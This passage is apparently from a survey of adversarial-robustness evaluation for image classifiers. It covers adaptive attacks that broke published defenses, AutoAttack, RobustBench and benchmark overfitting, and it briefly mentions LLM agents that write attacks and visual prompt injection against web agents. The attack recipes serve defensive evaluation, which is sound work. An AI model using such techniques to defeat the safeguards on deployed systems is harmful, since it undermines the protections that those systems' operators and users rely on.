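Several detectors thus performed very well only when the attacker didn't know about them. An attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge. For example, against the detector that adds an extra label, 98% of the adversarial examples made on a copy of the model also fooled the real one, with changes only 4% larger than on undefended models.

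Carlini and Wagner also found why the detector based on image components had seemed to work. Border pixels in the digit images are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them. The detector relied on this quirk of the dataset, which an attacker can avoid by leaving the border unchanged.

Some researchers later cited Carlini and Wagner's study to justify testing only against the zero-knowledge attacker. The two had included that attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against it. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the two regretted not making this clear, and asked people to stop citing the study to justify such limited testing.

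### One loss with two goals

To beat a detector, the attacker has to fool the classifier and look natural to the detector with the same image. Carlini and Wagner did this by putting both goals into a single loss. The kernel density detector is a good example. It takes the values in the network's last hidden layer, h(x), and compares them with those of the training images that have the predicted label t:

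$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here Xₜ is the set of those training images, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. K(x) is high if x resembles many of these images, and the detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold.

The basic attack looks for a nearby image x′ that the classifier gives the label t. It minimizes the squared distance plus a term ℓ that shrinks as the logit of t overtakes the others. Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty for looking suspicious:

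$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|^2 + c\left(\ell(x') + \max\left(-\log K(x') - m,\;0\right)\right)$$

The constant c sets the weight given to the attack's success relative to keeping the change small. The constant m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the new penalty disappears once x′ looks more typical than half of them.

Suppose that m is 20 and that an ordinary attack produces an image with −log K = 35. The image fools the classifier, but the penalty is 15 and the detector rejects it. The attacker then follows the gradient of the combined loss from that image until −log K drops to 20 and the penalty is zero. Carlini and Wagner used these two stages because fooling the classifier and evading the detector may need different values of c. The attack worked on digits, although the changes were large enough that people could begin to notice them.

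The dropout detector was harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner first combined the classifier and the detector in one function, as they had for other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They found that its uncertainty score was built from probabilities, which vary over many orders of magnitude, so no value of c balanced the goals. They then drew several fixed versions of the randomized network and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which worked 98% of the time.

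Both attempts were adaptive, so if the inventors had stopped after the first, they could have truthfully reported that their detector withstood an adaptive attack.

### Thirteen defenses with better evaluations

Three years later this had become the main problem. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To find out whether these better-tested defenses were robust, they examined thirteen from recent years of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences.

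Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea. When several seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported on every defense they had selected at the start, which rules out choosing the easily broken ones afterwards. However, the thirteen are not a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for published defenses in general.

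"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" circumvents all thirteen defenses it examines. It reports that at least three of the original papers had no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. The more interesting failures are the defenses whose papers did include one.

They describe several themes that recur in their attacks:

- Attack the whole defense. One defense compresses the image before classifying it, and its inventors had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the undefended network. An attack through both steps needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as with no defense.
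- Find the part that matters. The digit classifier that fell to random changes adds up four scores for each label, but only one of them differed much between labels. An attack on that score alone brought accuracy below 5%.
- Choose a goal that suits the defense. One classifier picks the label whose fixed target point is nearest to the image's features. Standard attacks left it at 24% accuracy, and pushing the features straight toward each wrong target left less than 0.5%.
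- Use a loss that really measures success. Some attacks would fail even if they maximized their loss perfectly.
- Try different search methods, with enough steps and repeats.
- If the defense includes adversarial training, train against an attack that works on it. Otherwise the combination can be weaker than adversarial training alone.

Their overriding advice was to keep attacks simple, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed.

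**k-Winners-Take-All** is designed to make gradients useless to the attacker. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down. The gradient therefore describes the loss only very close to the current image and doesn't show the attacker which larger changes would increase it.

The defense's inventors reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training. They had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps without repeats, and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope of the loss around each point from 20,000 random perturbations. A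 hundred steps of this attack cut accuracy to 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

**The Odds are Odd.** This detector adds random noise δ to an image and measures how far the predicted label's lead shrinks. For predicted label y and any other label i, with logits z, it computes

$$\underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{\text{lead before noise}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\right]}_{\text{average lead after noise}}$$

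and rejects the image if the drop is too large for any i. The inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8.

Standard attacks trigger this detector in two ways. Projected gradient descent makes the model extremely confident, so the label has an abnormally large lead over the others, which noise can reduce. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change to the input stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label. The defense's designers had also tried projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation (EOT), which made the wrong label survive noise but left the model overconfident.

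Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an adversarial example with an ordinary lead. They took a natural image xₜ from another class and changed x until its logits matched:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial examples. When the attackers applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none. The defense's inventors had also used EOT, but with the wrong objective.

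### Why adaptive evaluations failed

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks. They thought many defense designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking what the new defense required. They also partly blamed papers that break defenses, which usually present the final attack but omit the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it.

Other evaluations failed because they were too complicated. One detector rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. Its inventors attacked it with a four-term loss that had no separate weights to balance the terms. Their projected gradient descent also didn't take the sign of the gradient, which made it very weak when the model was confident. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial example and moved it in a straight line back toward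 the original image, searching for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples.

The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed that the attacks worked. The others did not reply.

### Hard cases

**Changing only the step size and the number of steps.** One of the thirteen defenses trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels and averages their predictions. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε ≈ 2.5, under attacks that included projected gradient descent with 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues mostly just changed the settings:

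| Change to the attack, each added to the ones before | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Whether tuning an existing attack is enough depends on what the defense does. Running the original attacks for longer should count as adaptive in this case, because the attackers had read the defense, found nothing in it that would mask gradients, and concluded that the original attacks had stopped too early. The same tuning would not have been enough against k-Winners-Take-All, which does mask gradients.

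An attack on a randomized defense can fail because it takes too few random samples. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation used BPDA to get past the reconstruction and restarted the attack several times, but did not average over the random deletions at each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced accuracies of 35% for the standard model and 50% for the adversarially trained one. When they averaged 40 gradients per step, these fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% with the same network, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model less robust.

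Another random defense, which blends each image with others, was tested by averaging the perturbations from several failed attacks. Averaging the gradients within one attack works better, because averaging failed perturbations usually produces another that fails. Both evaluations nominally accounted for the randomness, but not effectively. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and checking that the attack then succeeds, because if it still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it.

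Some defenses run an optimization on every input at test time, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Researchers call these "adaptive defenses", a term unrelated to "adaptive attacks". They are slow and hard to compute gradients through, so their developers are tempted to attack the underlying classifier instead and test the full defense on the resulting adversarial examples.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine such defenses and found that every original paper had overestimated its defense's robustness. The table shows seven of the defenses, all on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. The last column is the accuracy of the same classifier without the defense.

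| What the defense does to each input | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model more confident in its first guess | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Pushes the image toward all labels at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Restores the structure of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Settles the features into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
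| Makes the image look natural to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of these defenses made their classifier slightly weaker. In some of the original papers, the problem was that AutoAttack by default returns an image unchanged when its attack on that image fails. Researchers who ran AutoAttack on an already robust classifier and passed the results to the full defense were therefore testing the defense mostly on clean images.

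Another defense corrects the network's internal values as it runs. Its inventors argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. At a smaller bound of ε = 2, Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% accuracy under an attack transferred from the bare classifier, and 5.6% under an attack that used an approximate gradient for the full defense. An attack on the bare classifier does not count as adaptive, even when attacking the full defense looks difficult.

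Some evaluations still use gradients that leave out part of the defense. *TARO* (2026) re-tested CLIPure, a defense that cleans images by optimizing them at test time. Earlier attacks had ignored part of how the cleaning depends on the input. With the full gradient, the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%. Some papers that propose test-time defenses also include attacks designed for them. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a defense that corrects an image only when a measured signal passes a threshold, and includes an attack that triggers the correction and then exploits it.

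An adversarially trained network runs like any other, with no extra component for the attacker to get around. Projected gradient descent can therefore be a reasonable adaptive attack, if the researcher has checked that nothing in the model interferes with it. But the model may resist only the attack it was trained against, as happened with single-step training. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known.

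An attacker may target a single component of a defense, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the four scores, because the attack succeeds only if the whole defense fails. But an inventor can't show that a defense is robust by reporting a failed attack on only the component they were proud of, because the weakness may lie elsewhere.

One defense gives each label a binary code and has a group of networks predict the digits. Its inventors reported 57% accuracy under attack and credited the codes for the robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found an unstable chain of logarithms in the step that merged the networks' predictions. Removing it and changing the loss lowered accuracy to below 20%, and a few standard improvements to the attack lowered it to below 5%. It is also a mistake to ignore a defense's new component. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a detector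 whose inventors reported 99% robust accuracy after attacking only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced this to less than 12%.

**Attacks designed by AI.** A language model that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it is adapting to the defense, and the definition does not require a human. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but they had fixed tools such as AutoAttack in mind. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues built an agent that broke 75% of defenses written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These figures are from March 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

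### When a failed attack is informative

The claim that no adaptive attack succeeds against a defense covers every possible attack within the threat model, but the defense's inventors can try only a few. Tramèr and colleagues give an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem, which says that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. No fixed list of attacks can therefore prove the claim. Without a mathematical proof, inventors can only show that they honestly tried to break their own defense and failed.

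A failed attack is much better evidence of robustness if the same attack succeeds where success is possible, for example when the researcher removes the protective parts of the defense or plants an adversarial example for the attack to find. In one case from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After a fix and more steps, the attack found every planted example, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The test doesn't catch every flaw, however. It passed an evaluation in which the attack worked but started from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

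The attack should also run until it converges, which Carlini and colleagues suggest checking by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the result stays the same. An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defense. If it doesn't, the defense's inventor probably adapted it badly. Inventors should also publish their code and trained model so that others can keep looking for attacks that work. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the ICLR defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

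The last requirement is a reason to believe that a better attack would not lower robust accuracy much further. Tramèr and colleagues had to give such a reason themselves when they evaluated a defense that uses one adversarially trained detector per label. They had expected the defense to survive because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right", but they found one flaw in the inventors' attack. It tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although it needed to fool only the one for the label the classifier had chosen. A loss aimed at one wrong label at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in the other.

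They stopped there, before accuracy reached zero, and explained why they thought the remaining robustness was mostly real. The defense was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes, and doubling its steps to 200 and restarting it ten times lowered accuracy by only one more point. They still invited readers to try to lower it further.

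## Standardized attacks and leaderboards

Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill. Two researchers may also design different attacks for the same defense, which makes their results hard to compare. A standardized attack avoids this problem because researchers run the same fixed procedure on every defense.

### Why researchers wanted a fixed attack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wrote that it had become very hard to judge a new defense without an independent test. They found bad evaluations even in papers that had tried to follow the 2019 guidance of Carlini and colleagues, which they thought was because every available attack had to be retuned for each new defense.

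Projected gradient descent depends heavily on its step size, which the researcher has to choose. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a researcher can't make up for a bad choice by running the attack longer. Most papers also relied on this attack or on weaker versions of it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reviewed other problems with earlier attempts to compare defenses. Two competitions at NeurIPS, in 2017 and 2018, ranked defenses only up to a deadline. The DEEPSEC platform tested many combinations of attacks and defenses, but Carlini criticized it for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case. The website robust-ml.org collected robustness claims but relied entirely on volunteers to attack them, and too few came forward to keep the site up to date.

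### AutoAttack, step by step

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one procedure, AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, to explore the permitted region, and shortens them when progress slows. With step size η and the projection Π from before, one update is

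$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

The first line is the ordinary step. The second mixes in a quarter of the previous move, so the search doesn't change direction too abruptly.

The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It does the same if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels, the step size starts at 16. Suppose the loss rises on 14 of the first 22 steps. That is 64%, so the step size drops to 8. If the loss then rises on 16 of the next 19 steps (84%), the step size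 stays at 8.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of projected gradient descent on 43 models. Using the ordinary training loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models with masked gradients, where an extreme step size worked best.

**The DLR loss.** The two versions of Auto-PGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy fails when the logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The other version uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

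$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, so the loss is positive when the model misclassifies the input. The denominator cancels the scale of the logits.

For example, if the correct label has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If a defense makes all the logits 100 times larger, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5, and its gradient doesn't change either. If the attack changes the original logits to 4, 4.5 and 1, the loss is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, and the model misclassifies the input.

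AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image toward one chosen wrong label t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

The denominator must change because t may be the label ranked third. In that case, if the model still classifies the input correctly, the original denominator would equal the numerator and the loss would stay at −1. The attack targets nine wrong labels in turn, which is all of them for CIFAR-10. On photographs, the targeted form beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by more than ten points.

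The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and succeeds if that change is within ε. At each step it treats the boundary as flat and moves toward it. AutoAttack again uses a version that targets nine wrong labels, one at a time, because considering every label at once takes too much memory when there are hundreds.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that move the model's output scores closer to a mistake. It can query the model up to 5,000 times per image. However, random search is usually weaker than following a good gradient.

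An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because robust accuracy means accuracy under the worst permitted change. Different attacks fail on different defenses. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with ε of about 8.

| Defense | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
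| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Controlling neural level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

FAB left the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All at 79.3%, the same as without an attack, while Square Attack was more effective against it than any gradient-based attack. On the level-set model, the cross-entropy loss was almost useless for attacks because the logits were so large. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary projected gradient descent far more effective.

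### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, mostly from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. The accuracy of one defense for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining deterministic model, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, compared with the 52.81% that the original paper had reported using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

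Croce and Hein had to change the procedure for randomized defenses. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, averaged Square Attack's queries too, and dropped FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that random variation can make them fail. Robust accuracy was below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

They did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They wanted it to become "the minimal test for any new defense".

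### RobustBench

RobustBench is a set of public leaderboards built on AutoAttack. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs with 100 labels) and ImageNet (larger photographs with 1,000 labels). The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4 on ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard limits the Euclidean distance to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Others measure accuracy without an attacker, on images with ordinary damage such as noise or fog. By 2021 the leaderboards held more than 120 entries, about half of them on the main CIFAR-10 list.

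Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defense, because they often stop standard attacks without making the model more robust:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input. Attacks that work without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs a new approximation for each defense.
- Classifiers with random parts. Averaging the gradients often works but not always, and the same image may get different labels on different runs, so even robust accuracy needs a new definition.
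- Classifiers that run an optimization on each input. Computing gradients through it is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually need a loss designed by hand.

These rules would have excluded most of the defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift them if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defenses. They preferred leaving some defenses out to publishing figures that might be far too high.

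To add an entry, researchers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The organizers may temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the entry as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the model.

Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a model listed on RobustBench. Each entry shows the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation and determines the ranking. The model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 list, 75.28%, ranks second because an adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Some developers supply the lower figure themselves. For MixedNUTS, which mixes an accurate network with a robust one, they adapted AutoAttack to the design and lowered the model's score from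 70.08% to 69.71%.

AutoAttack warns users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a black-box attack shouldn't add much if the gradients are useful. Croce and colleagues added the warning because Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defense by more than 10 points. When they ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

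### The leading entries

The table shows how the record on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list has risen, using the best known figures from the site. The years are when the papers appeared, and some papers are older than the leaderboard.

| Year | What the leading model used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
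| 2020 | A larger network and additional photographs | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images and a new network design | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 73.7% |

The record has risen by about 14 points since the start of 2020, with nearly half of the gain in 2020 itself. Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, and the later gains came largely from more training data and larger networks. The current leader still misclassifies 26% of images under attack, compared with 6% without an attack.

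On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% in 2020 for the one model they tested at a bound of 4 levels. By 2024, the record was about 59.6%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) then reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model adversarially trained on a collection of about a billion images. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures can't be compared directly, because the attacker may change each pixel only half as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

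The RobustBench leaderboard is still in use in 2026 but shows little sign of recent maintenance. In April 2026, the newest of the 99 entries on its main CIFAR-10 list dated from 2024. As of the end of August 2025, its code had last been changed on March 31, 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The top entry has therefore stayed the same for about two years, although researchers may have published better models without submitting them.

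*VanillaBench* (2026) nevertheless calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. It criticizes RobustBench for listing only robust models, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The CIFAR-10 list does include one ordinary network in its last row, with 94.78% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one, but a single network is a poor baseline for 98 defended models of very different sizes. *VanillaBench* finds that newer robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

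### Can a standardized attack replace an adaptive one?

When Tramèr and colleagues submitted their study of thirteen defenses in 2020, two reviewers suggested that AutoAttack disproved their claim that researchers need adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack was a "strong, non-adaptive baseline" and gave three reasons why it was not enough.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" reports that AutoAttack failed to break some defenses that the paper's own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All with 19% accuracy under attack, while the paper's attack reduced it to 0%. The paper also reports better results than AutoAttack on ME-Net and at least two other defenses.

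AutoAttack also works only on ordinary classifiers. Five of the thirteen defenses were detectors, and the hard part of attacking a detector is finding a loss that yields inputs that fool both the detector and the classifier. Another defense protected a speech recognition system, and one defended against attackers who change a limited number of pixels.

Finally, they described an easy way to build a bad defense that passes the test. A developer takes a classifier that Square Attack can't fool and adds a rounding step that masks the gradients. All four attacks then fail, but an attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past the defense.

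The k-Winners-Take-All results are not directly comparable because the two groups attacked different networks. According to RobustBench, the adaptive result of 0.16% came from an adversarially trained ResNet-18. AutoAttack's 18.5% came from a DenseNet-121, for which the lowest listed figure is 7.4%. The ME-Net results are mixed. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the plain version's accuracy to 15% and the adversarially trained version's to 32%, while the averaging form of AutoAttack reached 18.2% and 26.3%, possibly on different models. The other two arguments don't depend on such comparisons and are stronger.

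The main counterargument is that AutoAttack catches most careless errors with little effort. Croce and Hein found that it would have given a better estimate of robustness than the original evaluation for almost every model they tested, without anyone studying the defense. They estimated that it needs about as much computation as those original evaluations did on average. Even on k-Winners-Take-All, its best-known failure, AutoAttack removed three quarters of the error. The inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a network now known to be at most 7.4% robust, and AutoAttack lowered the estimate to 18.5%.

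A few models also allow a direct check of AutoAttack's accuracy, because they come with a proof that a certain share of images is safe. The true robust accuracy must lie between this proven share and AutoAttack's figure. For one such model on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a proven share of 32.24% and an AutoAttack result of 32.64%. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report 93.32% and 93.96%. No adaptive attack could lower either AutoAttack result by a full percentage point. But these networks were trained to make proofs possible, so AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

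The results of later attacks support the same conclusion. Of the 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a best known robust accuracy below the one AutoAttack measured. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 percentage points. The four largest differences, from 2.2 to 11.1 points, are all for networks with an unusual added component. This evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because most of the other 82 models may never have faced an adaptive attack.

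The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that most of the defenses in the AutoAttack study used adversarial training, which doesn't change the form of the finished network and so usually needs no adaptive attack. RobustBench's organizers accept that evaluating defenses in general requires adaptive attacks. In their FAQ, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry, they argue only that researchers can mostly avoid adaptive attacks by restricting which models they consider. RobustBench's rules exclude the rounding trick and most of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Croce and colleagues also thanked their NeurIPS reviewers for making their discussion of standardized and adaptive attacks more balanced.

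A reviewer can therefore conclude more from AutoAttack's successes than from its failures. If it breaks a defense within the stated bound, the robustness claim is wrong, and nobody needs to design another attack. If it fails on an ordinary adversarially trained network, the measured robust accuracy is probably close to the true value. If it fails on a defense with a new component, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the component protects the model or only interferes with AutoAttack. Even a correct implementation of AutoAttack can give misleading results if researchers run it against only part of the defense, as some inventors of test-time defenses did.

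### Do defenses become fitted to the benchmark?

A fixed test also encourages overfitting. Suppose a research group tries twenty designs and publishes the one with the highest score under AutoAttack. Some designs will score well because they are more robust, and others because they happen to disrupt one of the four attacks. Choosing by score favors both kinds, even if no one intends to cheat. Croce and colleagues worried about this "overadaptation" from the start and gave it as their reason for accepting adaptive attacks on the leaderboard.

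In four cases on the leaderboards, developers added a component to a strong model already on the list, so the model can be compared with and without it. Three of the cases use MeanSparse, which replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself. Within that range, small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. The fourth adds a neural ODE block, which settles the network's features into a stable state. The figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

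| Component | Dataset | Original model, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

In all four cases the component raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a simple adapted attack then brought it below the original model's. For MeanSparse, the attackers ran Auto-PGD with BPDA to get past the flat regions. For the ODE block, they made adversarial examples on the original model and transferred them to the model with the block. Two of the MeanSparse models would have set records if the leaderboard had relied on AutoAttack alone.

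AutoAttack's automatic warning was only a partial safeguard. The leaderboard marks the ODE model as potentially unreliable, but none of the three MeanSparse models.

These four cases show that a component can raise the benchmark score without adding robustness. They don't show that the developers tuned their designs to AutoAttack. They also can't show how common the problem is, because they were selected for having been successfully attacked.

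Ordinary adversarially trained models have lost much less accuracy to later attacks. In 2024, a new attack called MALT lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 model, published in 2023, by only 0.01 percentage points, from 42.67% to 42.66%. It lowered another model's from 38.83% to 38.77%. Both models predate MALT, so their developers could not have fitted them to it. MALT is a modest test, though, because it differs from AutoAttack mainly in how it chooses which wrong labels to target.

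Ma and colleagues found a subtler weakness, imbalanced gradients, in 6 of 17 adversarially trained models. They named label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to the wrong labels too, as a major cause. An ensemble of their own attack and others did better than AutoAttack on most of the 17 models.

Attacks can also become fitted to particular defenses. Researchers have repeatedly tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained models, including one by Mądry and colleagues. By 2021, the best and second-best attacks on the Mądry model differed by only 0.03 points, so a new attack could look like an improvement without being better in general. Croce and colleagues therefore published more than 80 of the leaderboard's models for researchers to test attacks on. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tested a program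 on models from the leaderboard. The program chooses its own combination of attacks instead of using the four that Croce and Hein had picked by hand.

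## Papers that break defenses as a kind of publication

Before there were leaderboards, researchers corrected claims of robustness by publishing papers that broke other people's defenses, and they still do. The main result of such a paper is that one or more published defenses do not work as claimed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, their test of how well AI models break defenses, Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

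### What a break adds without a new method

Many of these papers contribute evidence about a claim that other people may be relying on, rather than a new attack. A defense's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so a single attack that stays within the threat model and reduces accuracy below the claimed figure refutes the claim, however simple the attack is.

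A paper that breaks a defense often starts by replicating the original experiment, but the reported result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the accuracies reported for ME-Net, then lowered them with a better attack.

A paper that breaks a defense only has to show that a particular claim is false, and an old attack with better settings may be enough, whereas a paper that proposes a new attack has to show that the attack beats existing ones on many models. Breaks are also unusually easy to check. Anyone with the defended model and the adversarial images can measure how much the images were changed and count the model's errors, without understanding how the attacker found the images.

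The best-known papers, such as the 2017 study of ten detectors and the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, attack many defenses at once. This lets researchers show that different teams are making the same mistake. It also makes the work easier to publish because, according to Carlini and colleagues, academics don't usually count breaking one defense as a research contribution. A later example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), covers several classes of defense for AI agents that browse the web and starts its attacks from scratch for each defense.

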